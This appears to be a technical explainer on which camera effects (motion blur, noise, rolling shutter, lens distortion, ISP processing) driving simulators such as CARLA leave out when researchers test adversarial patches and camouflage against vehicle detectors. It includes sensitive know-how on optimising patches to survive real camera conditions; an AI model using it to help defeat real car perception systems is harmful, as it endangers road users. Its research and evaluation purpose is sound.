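# Camera effects missing from simulated tests of adversarial patches and camouflage

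## What does a real car camera do to a scene that a rendered frame leaves out?

Driver-assistance and self-driving systems use neural networks to find vehicles, people and signs in camera images. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that an attacker places in a scene and has optimised to make such a network err. Adversarial camouflage covers the surface of a three-dimensional object, such as a car, with this kind of pattern. Researchers often develop and test both in driving simulators, where a graphics engine renders images, or frames, of a virtual road. A real camera adds blur, noise and distortion and processes the image heavily. Rendered frames usually lack some or all of these effects.

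### Adversarial patterns and simulated tests

*Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) introduced the patch as a printed sticker. The image classifier VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence, but switched to "toaster" with 99% confidence when the sticker was on the table too. The attackers did not need to know the scene, lighting or camera angle in advance.

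Vehicles need something larger than a patch, because other road users see them from many sides. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that a patch covers only part of the body and loses its effect as the viewpoint changes. *CAMOU*, one of the first vehicle-camouflage studies, already used a simulator. The researchers trained a network to imitate both how the simulator painted a car and how the detector responded to the result, then searched for the paint that minimised the predicted detection score.

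Studies usually report the attack success rate, which is how often an attack makes a model fail on cases it otherwise handles correctly. Lyu and colleagues stuck their printed camouflage on a full-size Audi and collected 150 multi-camera samples of the car in normal paint and 150 in camouflage. They counted the cars that a model detected in normal paint but missed in camouflage. Against models whose internals the attacker could not see, the rate averaged 51.18%. The rate excludes cases where blur or darkness hides the car even in normal paint, so a bad image does not by itself count as a successful attack. Other studies use different measures. *Dynamic Deception* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) counted simulated drives in which two walking pedestrians with patterned shirts brought the car to a full stop, which happened in up to half of the runs.

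A pattern that works in one photograph may fail in the next, taken from a step to the left. The standard remedy is expectation over transformation, which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, developed. It means optimising a pattern over many random changes of view and image so that it works on average. For a patch, Brown and colleagues look for the *p* that makes the following average as large as possible:

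$$J(p) = \underset{t \in T,\; x,\; l}{\text{average}}\;\log P\big(y^{*} \,\big|\, A(x, l, t, p)\big)$$

Here *p* is the patch, *x* is a background image, *l* is a location in it, and *t* is a transformation, such as a rotation or a change of size, drawn from a chosen set *T*. The operator *A* transforms the patch and pastes it into the image, *y\** is the answer the attacker wants from the model, and *P* is the probability the model gives that answer. Each step draws new backgrounds, locations and transformations, then changes the patch slightly to make *y\** more probable.

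The result then depends on which transformations the set *T* contains. Athalye and colleagues included three-dimensional rendering and, for their printed objects, added camera noise, lighting changes and colour errors. The classifier mistook a printed turtle for a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and a printed baseball for an espresso in 59 of 100. They acknowledged that this *T* only approximated the true distribution, since capturing it would require modelling all the physics involved. Later work has often used a narrower set. *AdvScene* (2026) lists sensing noise among the things a physical attack must survive, but the transformations it names as the common remedy are rotation, scale, translation and illumination. If *T* omits a camera effect, the optimisation gives no indication of whether the pattern will survive it.

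*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) lists scale, safety, cost and repeatability as reasons to use simulators. Lyu and colleagues used CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, to produce each scene with and without the target car, which is impossible on a real road, and aimed their attack at the difference. They had 2,500 simulated samples for making the camouflage and 150 photographed samples for each paint job. Many physical tests are more modest still. For *R-PGA* (2026), researchers put their stickers on a 1:24 scale model of an Audi Q5.

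The price is what roboticists call the reality gap. Aljalbout and colleagues split it into parts, one of which concerns perception:

$$G_{\text{perc}} = \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[D\left(O_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,O_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s)\right)\right]$$

For a given state of the world *s*, *O* is the distribution of sensor readings, simulated or real, and *D* measures the distance between the two distributions. This distance is separate from the performance gap, which is the difference between results in simulation and in reality. The performance gap can be small even when *D* is not zero. For attacks, a missing camera effect matters to the extent that it changes the attack success rate, however odd the picture looks without it. Before running any attacks, Lyu and colleagues found that models trained on real road images did much worse on CARLA images, and they had to retrain the models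 on 500 simulated samples. That drop reflects differences in scenery, vehicles and lighting as well as the camera, so it provides little evidence about the camera alone.

### From the lens to the finished image

*SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024) reviews 77 papers on the security and robustness of vehicle cameras and concludes that attack research often overlooks the processing between the lens and the vision model. The stages below are in the order that light, and then data, passes through them.

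The lens is the first part of the camera to change the image. A wide-angle lens bends straight lines into curves, and this lens distortion grows towards the edges of the image. Lenses also focus different colours at slightly different points, which leaves coloured fringes (chromatic aberration). Light from the sun or a headlamp can scatter inside the lens and its barrel and wash out the surrounding area of the image (flare). If the sensor does not sit where the lens forms its sharpest image of an object, each point of that object spreads into a small disc (defocus).

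For each frame, every row of the sensor then collects light for a set period called the exposure time. Anything that moves across the image during that time smears along its path, which is motion blur. Too much light turns bright areas solid white and too little hides detail in dark ones, so software examines the finished images and adjusts the exposure time and signal amplification for the frames that follow. The brightness of a patch in the image therefore depends partly on what else is in view and on what was in view a moment earlier.

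Behind the lens, a grid of light-sensitive elements converts photons into electric charge. The elements measure the amount of light but not its colour, so manufacturers cover them with a mosaic of colour filters. In the common Bayer pattern, each two-by-two block of pixels has one red, one blue and two green filters. Each pixel measures a single colour, and these readings form the raw image. They contain noise, which is random variation from the arrival of photons and from the electronics. The regular grid also interferes with fine regular patterns in the scene and can produce false stripes, called moiré. Kühr and colleagues cite an attack that used moiré to disrupt object classification.

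Most current sensors have a rolling shutter, which exposes and reads the rows of an image one after another, so different rows record slightly different moments. If an object moves sideways relative to the camera, its lower rows appear shifted against its upper ones, and an upright post appears to lean. This effect is called rolling-shutter skew. A global shutter avoids it by exposing all pixels together. Sahin (2019), in *Long-Range, High-Resolution Camera Optical Design for Assisted and Autonomous Driving*, calls global shutters more desirable for cars, but adds that high-resolution sensors typically have rolling shutters because rolling-shutter pixels are simpler.

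The image signal processor (ISP), which may be hardware or software, turns the raw image into a colour image. Its central task, demosaicing, estimates the two missing colours at each pixel from the neighbouring pixels, which softens edges and lets colours bleed across them. The ISP commonly also reduces noise, sharpens edges and corrects the colour balance for the colour of the light. Tone mapping compresses a wide range of scene brightness into the limited range of the output image, and can leave pale or dark halos along strong edges. Some ISPs also correct lens distortion and chromatic aberration, so an effect that arises at the lens may be largely gone by the time the model receives the image. Outsiders can seldom check this, because many ISP pipelines are proprietary black boxes (Domeke, Kühr and colleagues, 2026, *Lights, Camera, Attack*).

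The last step is compression, if the system uses it. Lossy compression saves space or bandwidth by discarding fine detail, so later models never receive that detail.

### What a graphics engine delivers by default

A camera model calculates the image that a particular camera would produce from the light in a virtual scene. Elmquist, Serban and Negrut (2022), in *Camera simulation for robot simulation*, describe the usual starting point in game rendering as a simple pinhole model, in which every ray passes through a single point, so straight lines stay straight and everything is in focus at every distance. They rendered a course of traffic cones with a pinhole model and with a calibrated model of their real lens, and the cones near the edges of the image were visibly wider in the pinhole version.

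The engine also computes every row of the frame at the same instant, so the image has no motion blur or skew unless someone adds them. Each pixel gets full red, green and blue values, with no mosaic to fill in and no noise to remove. With one ray per pixel, a cone's outline is jagged, whereas a real pixel averages the light over its area. Engines approximate this averaging by tracing several rays per pixel.

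The engine's final step is tone mapping into sRGB, the standard colour format for computer screens, and game developers tune that step for human viewers. Elmquist and colleagues argue that in robotics a perception algorithm uses the image, so an image should count as realistic if the algorithm responds to it as it would to a real photograph. The conversion also limited how they could simulate sensor noise, which depends on the amount of light that reaches each pixel. Their frames were already in sRGB and the original light levels were unknown, so they added plain random noise instead of using more faithful noise models.

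Simulations can include these effects. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues, for example, set values for motion blur, shutter speed and aperture on their CARLA camera.

### How car cameras differ from phone cameras

Car cameras must handle tunnel exits and headlamps on unlit roads, so car makers often choose high-dynamic-range (HDR) sensors, which record very bright and very dark areas in the same frame. One method takes several exposures in quick succession and merges them, using short exposures for the highlights and long ones for the shadows. Because the exposures happen at different moments, a moving object can leave a faint double, called a ghost. The other method puts more than one light-sensitive element in each pixel and records the range in parallel, which shortens the time gap that causes ghosts. *ISETHDR* (2024) simulated an automotive sensor of this kind, which combines three captures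 from a large and a small element. Flare saturated wide areas of the large element's image, but the small element kept enough contrast there to show a motorcyclist. The combined image also kept a deer visible in the dark part of the scene.

Real car cameras differ more clearly from rendered frames in how they record colour. Some automotive sensors replace the Bayer pattern with red-clear-clear-clear (RCCC), in which one pixel in four has a red filter and the other three have none, because, according to Sahin, Bayer filters block about two thirds of the visible light. An RCCC sensor measures mainly overall brightness and redness, so it records green and blue areas of equal brightness as much the same. Red-clear-clear-blue sensors keep somewhat more colour information. A simulator's ordinary red-green-blue output doesn't match either type of sensor.

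Phones are a misleading guide to how car cameras focus. A phone refocuses constantly and sometimes picks the wrong object, whereas Sahin states that driving cameras are typically fixed-focus. Kühr and colleagues describe both fixed and adjustable lenses, but their pipeline is a general one and not specific to cars. The two long-range lenses in Sahin's paper give sharp images from 41 or 51 metres to infinity without moving any part. More recent evidence agrees. To study defocus in *Estimating the effect of age-induced defocus on object detection performance*, Pandey, Kühn and colleagues (2025) had to modify an up-to-date automotive camera so that its sensor could move. Autofocus for cars exists but is new. Digital Camera World's *Meet the world's FIRST autofocus automotive camera* describes a product from the Canadian firm Sheba Microsystems as apparently the first.

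Most car cameras have a fixed focus, so the effect to simulate is defocus that develops slowly, rather than autofocus error. The manufacturer sets the sensor at the sharpest point for one design temperature, but heat and cold then shift the lens elements and change the glass. Pandey and colleagues also list ageing as a cause. Ben Mrad (2025), in *Maintaining Image Quality in High-Resolution Automotive Cameras from -40°C to +105°C*, reports that a fixed-focus reference camera lost sharpness at extreme temperatures. Ben Mrad runs Sheba Microsystems and so has a commercial interest in autofocus cameras, but the direction of the finding matches the other two sources. Defocus in a car camera hardly changes from one frame to the next except with the object's distance, so a simulated patch test can hold it at a chosen value instead of imitating a focusing algorithm.

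The table lists the effects in the order in which they arise.

| Effect | Cause | Depends on motion? | Depends on light level? | Depends on position in the image? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lens distortion | Lens departs from a pinhole view | No | No | Yes, grows towards the edges |
| Chromatic aberration | Lens focuses colours at different points | No | No | Yes, usually worse at the edges |
| Flare | Stray light inside the lens and barrel | No | Yes | Yes, relative to bright sources |
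| Defocus | Sensor lies off the point of sharpest focus | No, but on object distance and temperature | No | Somewhat |
| Motion blur | Movement during the exposure time | Yes | Yes, dim scenes need longer exposures | Yes, often stronger towards the edges |
| Over- or underexposure | Exposure settings do not suit part of the scene | Indirectly, as the car enters new lighting | Yes | No |
| Noise | Random photon arrivals and electronics | No | Yes | No |
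| Moiré | Fine pattern interferes with the pixel grid | No | No | No |
| Rolling-shutter skew | Rows record different moments | Yes | No | Yes, by row |
| HDR ghosting | Merged exposures come from different moments | Yes | Yes | No |
| Soft edges and colour bleeding | Demosaicing estimates missing colours | No | No | No |
| Halos and lost contrast | Tone mapping compresses brightness | No | Yes | No |
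| Compression artefacts | Lossy coding discards fine detail | In video, yes | No | No |

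## Which camera effects do driving simulators produce, and which do attack studies switch on?

Both Lyu and colleagues and Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues used CARLA, an open-source simulator that runs on the game engine Unreal Engine. Its colour camera can imitate a lens, automatic exposure and motion blur, but has no documented settings for rolling shutter, raw images or an ISP. The same camera settings produce motion blur in one CARLA release and none in another.

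### CARLA's colour camera

CARLA's *Sensors reference* lists these defaults for the colour camera in the Unreal Engine 4 version.

| Setting | Default | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Image size | 800 × 600 pixels | |
| Horizontal field of view | 90° | |
| Exposure mode | Histogram | Adjusts brightness automatically from the spread of bright and dark pixels |
| Shutter speed | 200 | 1/200 of a second, or 5 ms |
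| ISO | 100 | Sensor sensitivity |
| Aperture | f/1.4 | Width of the lens opening |
| Focus distance | 10 m | Distance at which the image is sharpest |
| Motion blur strength | 0.45 | From 0 (none) to 1 |
| Motion blur limit | 0.35 | Longest smear, as a percentage of image width |
| Chromatic aberration | 0 | Off |
| Lens flare | 0.1 | Weak |
| White balance | 6,500 K | Fixed, with no automatic correction |

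With these defaults, a pattern covers few pixels. In a pinhole view, a car 1.8 metres wide and 40 metres ahead appears about 18 pixels wide, and a patch on its tailgate appears narrower.

One switch, on by default, controls the engine's post-process effects, which are filters the engine runs before it delivers the frame. CARLA lists darkened corners, grain, a glow around bright lights, automatic exposure, lens flare and depth of field (blur on objects nearer or farther than the focus distance). The default focus distance is 10 metres, so a researcher who wants to imitate Sahin's long-range car lenses has to set a much longer one.

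"Default settings" is also an incomplete description of a camera, because CARLA's defaults vary by version and operating system. An older edition of CARLA's *Cameras and sensors* documentation gives an ISO of 1,200 and a shutter speed of 1/60 of a second. By ordinary photographic arithmetic, these values would make an image 40 times brighter than today's defaults. Automatic exposure can hide this difference, but manual exposure may not. Even within one release, the default exposure compensation is +0.75 on Linux and 0 on Windows. The scale is logarithmic, so +0.75 makes an image about 1.7 times brighter. CARLA's developers chose different values because the two systems produced different images at the same setting, so a script that copies the Linux value to Windows may change the brightness of every frame.

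### Lens models

The standard camera has six lens-distortion settings. The reference lists their ranges but no formula. One of them, `lens_k`, defaults to −1 instead of 0, so a researcher who needs an exact pinhole view should check that straight edges look straight in the image.

A newer wide-angle camera offers several documented lens models, although it too defaults to an ordinary perspective view. The most useful option for matching a real lens is the Kannala-Brandt model, because CARLA's version matches the one in OpenCV, a widely used computer-vision library. Researchers can therefore calibrate a real camera in OpenCV and copy the coefficients. The model places a ray that arrives at angle *θ* from the lens axis at this distance from the image centre:

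$$r(\theta) = f\,\theta\,\left(1 + k_0\theta^2 + k_1\theta^4 + k_2\theta^6 + k_3\theta^8\right)$$

Here *f* is the focal length in pixels and the *k* coefficients describe the lens. For a pinhole camera, *r* = *f* tan *θ*. With CARLA's default coefficients, a ray at 45° lands 0.83*f* from the image centre, which is 17% closer than the 1.00*f* of a pinhole camera.

CARLA's wide-angle camera has the better lens, but CARLA documents settings only for its projection, image size and timing, and none for its exposure, motion blur or flare. According to CARLA's *LATEST Changes*, the fisheye camera in the Unreal Engine 5 version renders up to six flat views and combines them into one image.

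### What the settings leave out

The reference has no setting for rolling shutter, for a raw image with a colour-filter mosaic, or for compression. The standard output has eight bits each for red, green and blue. The source code also contains a 16-bit option, which is off by default. Because the camera captures its image after the tone curve, this option would give finer steps between pixel values but not a raw image.

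CARLA has adjustable noise for its lidar, satellite-positioning and motion sensors, but not for its colour camera. The list of post-process effects includes grain, but no camera attribute controls it. In the Unreal Engine 5 version, users can adjust film grain in the Unreal editor, as CARLA's *Camera post-process presets* explains.

CARLA itself adds no noise when a user raises the ISO, although raising it on a real camera amplifies noise along with the signal. In *SceneCaptureSensor.cpp*, a 2026 source file from CARLA's Unreal Engine 5 version, the function behind `iso` passes one number to Unreal as the camera's ISO, and a separate function sets the grain. At most, the ISO setting changes the brightness. Researchers can check what Unreal does with the number in their own build by rendering a plain grey wall at a low and a high ISO, matching the brightness and comparing the variation between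 neighbouring pixels.

### How the 2026 code calculates motion blur

CARLA's documented settings have separate values for shutter speed and blur strength, so a user can set a fast shutter and heavy blur at the same time. The 2026 code links blur to exposure time, as in a real camera, but still does not use the shutter-speed setting.

For each frame, the code first reads *E*, the factor by which the camera's automatic exposure is currently scaling the light in the scene. It converts *E* into an exposure time *t* for a lens with f-number *N*, and keeps the result between 0.05 and 20 ms. Dividing by Δ*t*, the simulated time since the camera's previous frame, gives the blur strength *b*:

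$$t = \text{clamp}\left(1.2\,N^2E,\; 0.05\text{ ms},\; 20\text{ ms}\right), \qquad b = \min\left(1,\; \frac{t}{\Delta t}\right)$$

A strength of 1 means that objects smear along their whole path between two frames. The default *N* is 2.

Photographers measure scene brightness in exposure values, where each step up doubles the light and full sun is about 15. At that level, the formula gives an exposure time of 0.12 ms. A camera that takes 20 frames a second has 50 ms between frames, so the blur strength is 0.002, which means almost no blur. In a dim street with an exposure value of 5, the formula gives 125 ms. The code cuts this to 20 ms, for a blur strength of 0.4.

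On the same scale and at the same frame rate, the old fixed default strength of 0.45 corresponds to an exposure time of 22.5 ms. This is longer than the new code's night-time maximum and about 200 times the 0.1 ms that CARLA's developers give as typical of a machine-vision car camera by day. A separate limit on smear length reduces the error by capping smears at 0.35% of the image, or just under 3 pixels for an 800-pixel image. With the old default, a daytime test can still have blur that a real camera would hardly show, and the limit can leave a night-time test with too little blur.

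The new calculation has gaps of its own:

- The f-number in the formula is a global setting, separate from each camera's aperture. An f/1.4 lens would need only about half the exposure time that the code calculates for f/2.
- A comment in the code explains that scenes too dark for a 20 ms exposure get more gain instead. The blur calculation adds no grain to go with it, so a night frame gains realistic blur without the noise that would accompany it.
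- The calculation does not change the limit on smear length. Long exposures have their full effect only if that limit is high enough.

The 2026 code in the same file makes a new camera's exposure settle by the second image. Before, a new camera started from a default exposure and took seconds to adapt, which could turn the sky white in its first images. In builds without this fix, a study that creates a new camera for every viewpoint and keeps the first frame may test its pattern at the wrong brightness.

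### Which releases have motion blur

CARLA has two parallel versions. The 0.9 releases run on Unreal Engine 4, and *CARLA 0.10.0 Release with Unreal Engine 5.5!* (MattRoweEAIF, 2024) announced the first release on Unreal Engine 5. According to the announcement, CARLA now turns motion blur off below 1080p "to avoid artefacts", unlike in release 0.9.15.

The 0.9 documentation has no rule that keeps motion blur off below 1080p. CARLA's *Cameras and sensors* for release 0.9.6 gives a blur strength of 0.45 at 800 × 600 pixels, and the current reference gives the same values. *CARLA 0.9.16 Release* (MattRoweEAIF, 2025) mentions no change to motion blur. The phrase "as before" in the 2026 code, which describes this rule, therefore refers to 0.10.0 and not to the 0.9 releases.

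| CARLA build | Below 1920 × 1080 | At 1920 × 1080 or above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9.6, 0.9.15 and 0.9.16 | On, fixed strength | On, fixed strength |
| 0.10.0 | Off | On |
| 2026 code, default | Depends on exposure time | Depends on exposure time |
| 2026 code, exposure link switched off | Off | On, fixed strength |

The entries for the 0.9 releases are based on documentation. A short test that renders the same moving car at blur strengths of 0 and 1 and compares the frames can confirm them. The 2026 code is newer than either numbered release. As of June 2026, the list of changes since 0.10.0 did not yet include exposure-linked blur, so a study that benefits from it must have used a recent development build.

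In the 2026 code, the size rule applies to any image less than 1,920 pixels wide or less than 1,080 pixels high, which includes frames of 1,280 × 720, 1,600 × 900 and even 2,048 × 1,024 pixels. If version 0.10.0 applies the same test, a study run at one of these sizes will produce sharp frames even with the blur strength set to its maximum, while the same script on 0.9.16 will produce blur. A difference in attack success rate between the two versions could then come from the camera, the new engine's lighting or the remodelled vehicles.

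Attack researchers have good reasons to stay with the 0.9 releases. MattRoweEAIF notes that users of 0.10.0 cannot change the weather or the sun's position, and that most of the older towns are missing. The function that applies a new texture to an object also works on fewer objects, which matters to anyone who wants to repaint cars.

### Artefacts that no camera has

A game engine creates motion blur by filtering a sharp image, rather than by simulating the light collected over an exposure time. It works out how far each visible point has moved since the previous frame, stores this as one motion vector per pixel, and smears each pixel's colour along its vector.

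Epic Games' *Motion Blur* explains that the filter cannot blur moving shadows or reflections, because each pixel has only one vector, which describes the surface's motion. If a tree's reflection slides across a shiny camouflaged door, a real camera blurs the reflection but the engine leaves it sharp. The filter can also produce artefacts where fast-moving objects cross, such as when a camouflaged car passes behind another vehicle. Epic Games adds that Unreal Engine 4.26 computes the motion map at reduced resolution, which makes it less precise around small objects and thin edges.

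Epic Games offers film-makers a more faithful method, which renders several images while the virtual shutter is open and averages them. This blurs shadows and reflections correctly but multiplies the rendering time. It also makes the simulation advance unevenly, in very short time steps while the shutter is open and one long step while it is closed. Some physics simulations behave differently with uneven steps, so a driving study using this method would have to check that its vehicles still moved the same way.

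Temporal anti-aliasing causes another kind of artefact. The engine smooths jagged edges by shifting the view by a fraction of a pixel in each frame and blending the result with earlier frames. If it estimates a surface's motion incorrectly, pixels from earlier frames remain as a faint trail, and fine texture can soften or shimmer. An adversarial pattern consists largely of fine, high-contrast texture, so the blending can weaken it in a way that a real camera would not. Blending can also hide flicker that would otherwise disrupt the pattern, so it is hard to predict whether a simulated test will understate or overstate the attack's effect.

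The Unreal Engine 5 version of CARLA can also render at reduced resolution and enlarge the image with Nvidia's DLSS, a neural network that reconstructs detail from several frames. CARLA leaves this option off by default. If a user turns it on, CARLA renders at 50% of the output resolution unless the user changes that setting, and the vision model receives a pattern that DLSS has partly redrawn. Computers without Nvidia hardware use simple interpolation instead, so the same experiment can produce different patterns on different machines.

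### Two other simulators

monoDrive, a commercial driving simulator, comes closer to a car camera's sensor. monoDrive's *Camera* describes a gain setting that makes the image grainier and limits on exposure time that control motion blur. The example configuration allows 0.5 to 1.4 ms. The simulator can also produce raw images with any two-by-two pattern of red, green, blue and clear filters, including the automotive RCCC pattern. The example leaves this off. The developers included it because demosaicing creates artefacts that perception systems have met in their training images.

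However, simulator settings may not behave like the camera controls they are named after. In monoDrive's documentation, raising the f-stop makes the image brighter and adds motion blur, but on a real lens it lets in less light. The `dynamic_range` setting controls gain in one version and contrast in a later one. The later version also has a separate control for Gaussian noise, which is random variation that follows a bell curve.

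Unity Simulation, a robotics simulator built on the Unity game engine, starts from a cleaner image. Unity's *What is an RGB camera?* states that the sensor reports the exact rendered colour by default. Users can add Gaussian noise, which the simulator draws separately for each colour channel of each pixel. Unlike real sensor noise, it is equally strong in bright and dark areas. Users can also turn on lens distortion and compress the output as lossy JPG or lossless PNG.

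| Effect | CARLA 0.9 | monoDrive | Unity Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | On, fixed strength | Depends on exposure limits | No setting listed |
| Noise | Grain effect without a setting | Adjustable | Off, Gaussian noise optional |
| Lens distortion | Separate wide-angle camera, plus basic settings | Separate fisheye cameras | Off, optional |
| Raw image with colour-filter mosaic | No setting listed | Optional | No setting listed |
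| Rolling shutter | No setting listed | No setting listed | No setting listed |
| Compression | No setting listed | No setting listed | Off, optional |

All three simulators leave out rolling shutter, so researchers who need it have to add it themselves. monoDrive's raw images still have to be processed by an image signal processor (ISP) that resembles the one in the car.

### What attack studies switch on

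Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues set motion blur, shutter speed and aperture values in CARLA, though one study cannot show how often attack researchers adjust the camera. A list of these settings reveals little about the images. CARLA's code uses the aperture value for depth of field, and the shutter speed does not lengthen the blur. The blur value works at any image size in the 0.9 releases, but only in large images in 0.10.0. The 2026 code overrides the blur value unless the user switches the exposure link off. Readers therefore need to know the release and the image size to tell whether the driving model received blurred frames. None of these settings adds sensor noise, rolling-shutter skew, demosaicing or compression.

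Automatic exposure can affect even a study that keeps the default camera settings. The attack by Lyu and colleagues, for example, relies on comparing frames with and without the target car. In CARLA's default exposure mode, a large white or black car can change the brightness of the whole frame, including the surrounding road and buildings. Part of the difference between the two frames would then come from the camera adjusting its exposure. The same can happen when a study compares normal paint with a much darker camouflage. Manual exposure removes this confounder, but it also removes an adjustment that a real car camera would make.

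Many simulated tests would have no motion blur at any setting, because the car and the camera are both stationary. Moving one camera between viewpoints, however, can smear the first image at each new position, because the engine calculates motion from the camera's previous frame and a jump can look like very fast movement. Discarding the first few frames at each viewpoint avoids this and lets the exposure settle.

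Turning off all post-process effects and rerunning the attack would not show clearly how much the camera matters. In the 2026 code, the switch also changes the output to linear brightness values, so the image differs in contrast as well as in blur, flare and exposure. Changing one setting at a time, with the exposure fixed, would show which effect changed the attack success rate.

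## How much do motion, focus and the lens change a patch at driving speed?

At 72 km/h, a car's camera blurs a roadside patch 15 metres ahead by a few hundredths of a pixel in daylight and by about five pixels on a dim street, entirely because the exposure is longer. Rolling-shutter skew at that distance stays below one pixel, and defocus and lens distortion do not depend on speed. Most of these figures have to come from geometry, because researchers who test patches on real roads tend to drive at 15 km/h or less.

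### Image motion on a straight road

In a pinhole view, a point *X* metres to the side of the camera's axis and *Z* metres ahead appears *x* = *fX*/*Z* pixels from the image centre. Here *f* is the focal length in pixels, which equals half the image width divided by the tangent of half the field of view. A camera 1,920 pixels wide with a 90° view has *f* = 960. As the car approaches at *v* metres per second, *Z* shrinks, and the point moves outwards across the image at this speed:

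$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{fXv}{Z^2}$$

A patch 3 metres to the side and 15 metres ahead of a car driving at 20 m/s (72 km/h) moves across the image at 256 pixels per second. The length of the smear is this speed multiplied by the exposure time. The smear is 0.03 pixels long at 0.1 ms, which CARLA's developers consider a typical daytime exposure, and 5.1 pixels long at 20 ms, the longest exposure in CARLA's 2026 code.

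The same formula holds for height above or below the axis. On a straight road, every stationary point therefore moves through the image directly away from the spot the car is heading for, and the resulting blur is called radial blur.

Motion blur depends on the camera's speed relative to the patch. A patch on the tailgate of a car ahead hardly smears if both cars drive equally fast. A patch on an oncoming car driving at the camera's speed smears twice as much as one on a parked car. A pedestrian crossing the road 15 metres ahead at 1.5 m/s adds about 2 pixels of sideways smear in a 20 ms exposure.

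A higher resolution does not change the smear as a share of the patch's width. A patch *W* metres wide covers *fW*/*Z* pixels, so that share is *Xvt*/(*ZW*), which does not depend on *f*. CARLA's default camera, with 800 pixels across 90°, would record a smear of only 2.1 pixels in the same scene, but the patch would be smaller in the same proportion.

### What the smear does to a pattern

Guo, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Watch out! Motion is Blurring the Vision of Your Deep Neural Networks*, used motion blur itself as an attack. To fool an image classifier, they computed blur that gave some moments of the exposure more weight than others. When they moved from edited images to real camera movement, they had to weight every moment equally, because a real camera may be unable to produce the weights computed for the attack.

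With equal weights, the effect on a striped pattern has a simple formula. Suppose the brightness of the stripes rises and falls as a cosine with period *p*, the width of one light and one dark stripe together. Averaging over a smear of length *b* gives:

$$\frac{1}{b}\int_{-b/2}^{b/2}\cos\frac{2\pi(x+u)}{p}\,du \;=\; \frac{\sin(\pi b/p)}{\pi b/p}\,\cos\frac{2\pi x}{p}$$

The stripes keep their spacing, but their contrast is multiplied by |sin(π*b*/*p*)/(π*b*/*p*)|, where *b* is the length of the smear and *p* is the stripe period. For *b* = 5.1 and *p* = 8 pixels, 45% of the contrast remains. Stripes twice as wide keep 84%. When the smear is exactly one period long, the stripes vanish, and when it is slightly longer, they reappear faintly with light and dark swapped. Stripes that run along the direction of motion keep their full contrast.

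The table applies this to a patch 0.9 metres wide whose stripes repeat every 12.5 cm, or every 8 pixels at 15 metres. The patch is again 3 metres to the side, and the car drives at 20 m/s.

| Distance ahead | Patch width | Smear in 0.1 ms | Smear in 20 ms | Stripe contrast left after 20 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 14 pixels | 0.002 pixels | 0.3 pixels | 96% |
| 30 m | 29 pixels | 0.006 pixels | 1.3 pixels | 84% |
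| 15 m | 58 pixels | 0.03 pixels | 5.1 pixels | 45% |
| 7.5 m | 115 pixels | 0.1 pixels | 20 pixels | 19%, light and dark swapped |

At night, motion blur degrades the patch most at close range, where the patch covers the most pixels. At 60 metres, the camera's resolution is the limit instead, because one period of the pattern covers only two pixels. In daylight, the blur stays below one pixel until the patch leaves the image 3 metres ahead of the camera, so leaving motion blur out of a simulated daytime test on a straight road makes almost no difference.

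A patch that loses contrast may still work, because the model may respond mainly to the coarse parts of the pattern. Attackers often favour coarse patterns anyway. They commonly penalise differences between neighbouring pixels during optimisation, which makes the pattern smoother. *ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) uses this penalty so that the patch still works at low image resolution. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) builds patches from superpixels, which are groups of neighbouring pixels, and reports that the coarser structure keeps them effective over a wider range of sizes in the image. The stripe formula predicts that coarse patterns also have an advantage under motion blur, but the evidence about size does not establish this.

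### Turning and vibration

When the car turns, the image moves sideways. Its speed near the centre is *fω* pixels per second, where *ω* is the turning rate in radians per second. At 30° per second, the example camera's image moves at 503 pixels per second, which smears it by 10 pixels in a 20 ms exposure and 0.05 pixels in a 0.1 ms exposure.

Turning smears a faraway patch by as many pixels as a near one, because distance does not appear in this formula. At 60 metres the 0.9-metre patch is 14 pixels wide, and a 10-pixel smear wipes out most of its pattern. Driving straight at 20 m/s would smear the same patch by a third of a pixel.

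A car turning a street corner rotates at 30° per second while moving at perhaps 6 m/s (22 km/h). At 20 m/s, the same rate of turn would need a sideways acceleration greater than gravity. The heaviest blur in a night-time city test may therefore come at low speed, and a simulated test that only drives straight will miss it. CARLA's older blur settings would also understate this blur, because the turn would smear an 800-pixel image by 4.2 pixels and the default limit caps smears at just below 3 pixels.

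Vibration also rotates the camera, often up and down. A rotation of 3° per second smears the image by one pixel during a 20 ms exposure, and a camera that pitches by only 0.05° either way, ten times a second, briefly reaches that rate. In a 0.1 ms exposure, the same smear would take about 600° per second, so vibration blur is another night-time effect. Up-and-down rotation also weakens horizontal stripes, which forward motion leaves intact on a patch at camera height. These figures show the image's sensitivity to shaking, but how fast car cameras rotate on rough roads has to be measured on the vehicle, and patch studies do not appear to report such measurements.

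### Rolling-shutter skew

Suppose a sensor takes 30 ms to read 1,080 rows, or 28 microseconds per row. A patch 0.9 metres tall and 15 metres ahead covers 58 rows, so the sensor reads the patch's bottom edge 1.6 ms after its top edge. At 256 pixels per second, the patch moves 0.4 pixels in that time and appears to lean by 0.4°. On the street corner, it moves 0.8 pixels and appears to lean by 0.8°. The skew grows in proportion to the assumed readout time.

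Exposure time does not affect the skew, so in daylight the skew is about 16 times as long as the motion blur. It is still small compared with the changes that attackers train for. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) rotated their patches at random by up to 20° in either direction during optimisation. The skew makes a patch lean by less than 1°. This is not quite the same as rotating it, but a patch that still works when rotated by 20° is unlikely to fail because of such a small lean.

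Larger and closer objects shift by more pixels. At 20 m/s, the top of a parked lorry 4 metres tall, 7.5 metres ahead and 3 metres to the side would shift by 15 pixels relative to the bottom. The lorry would still appear to lean by only 1.6°, because it also covers more rows.

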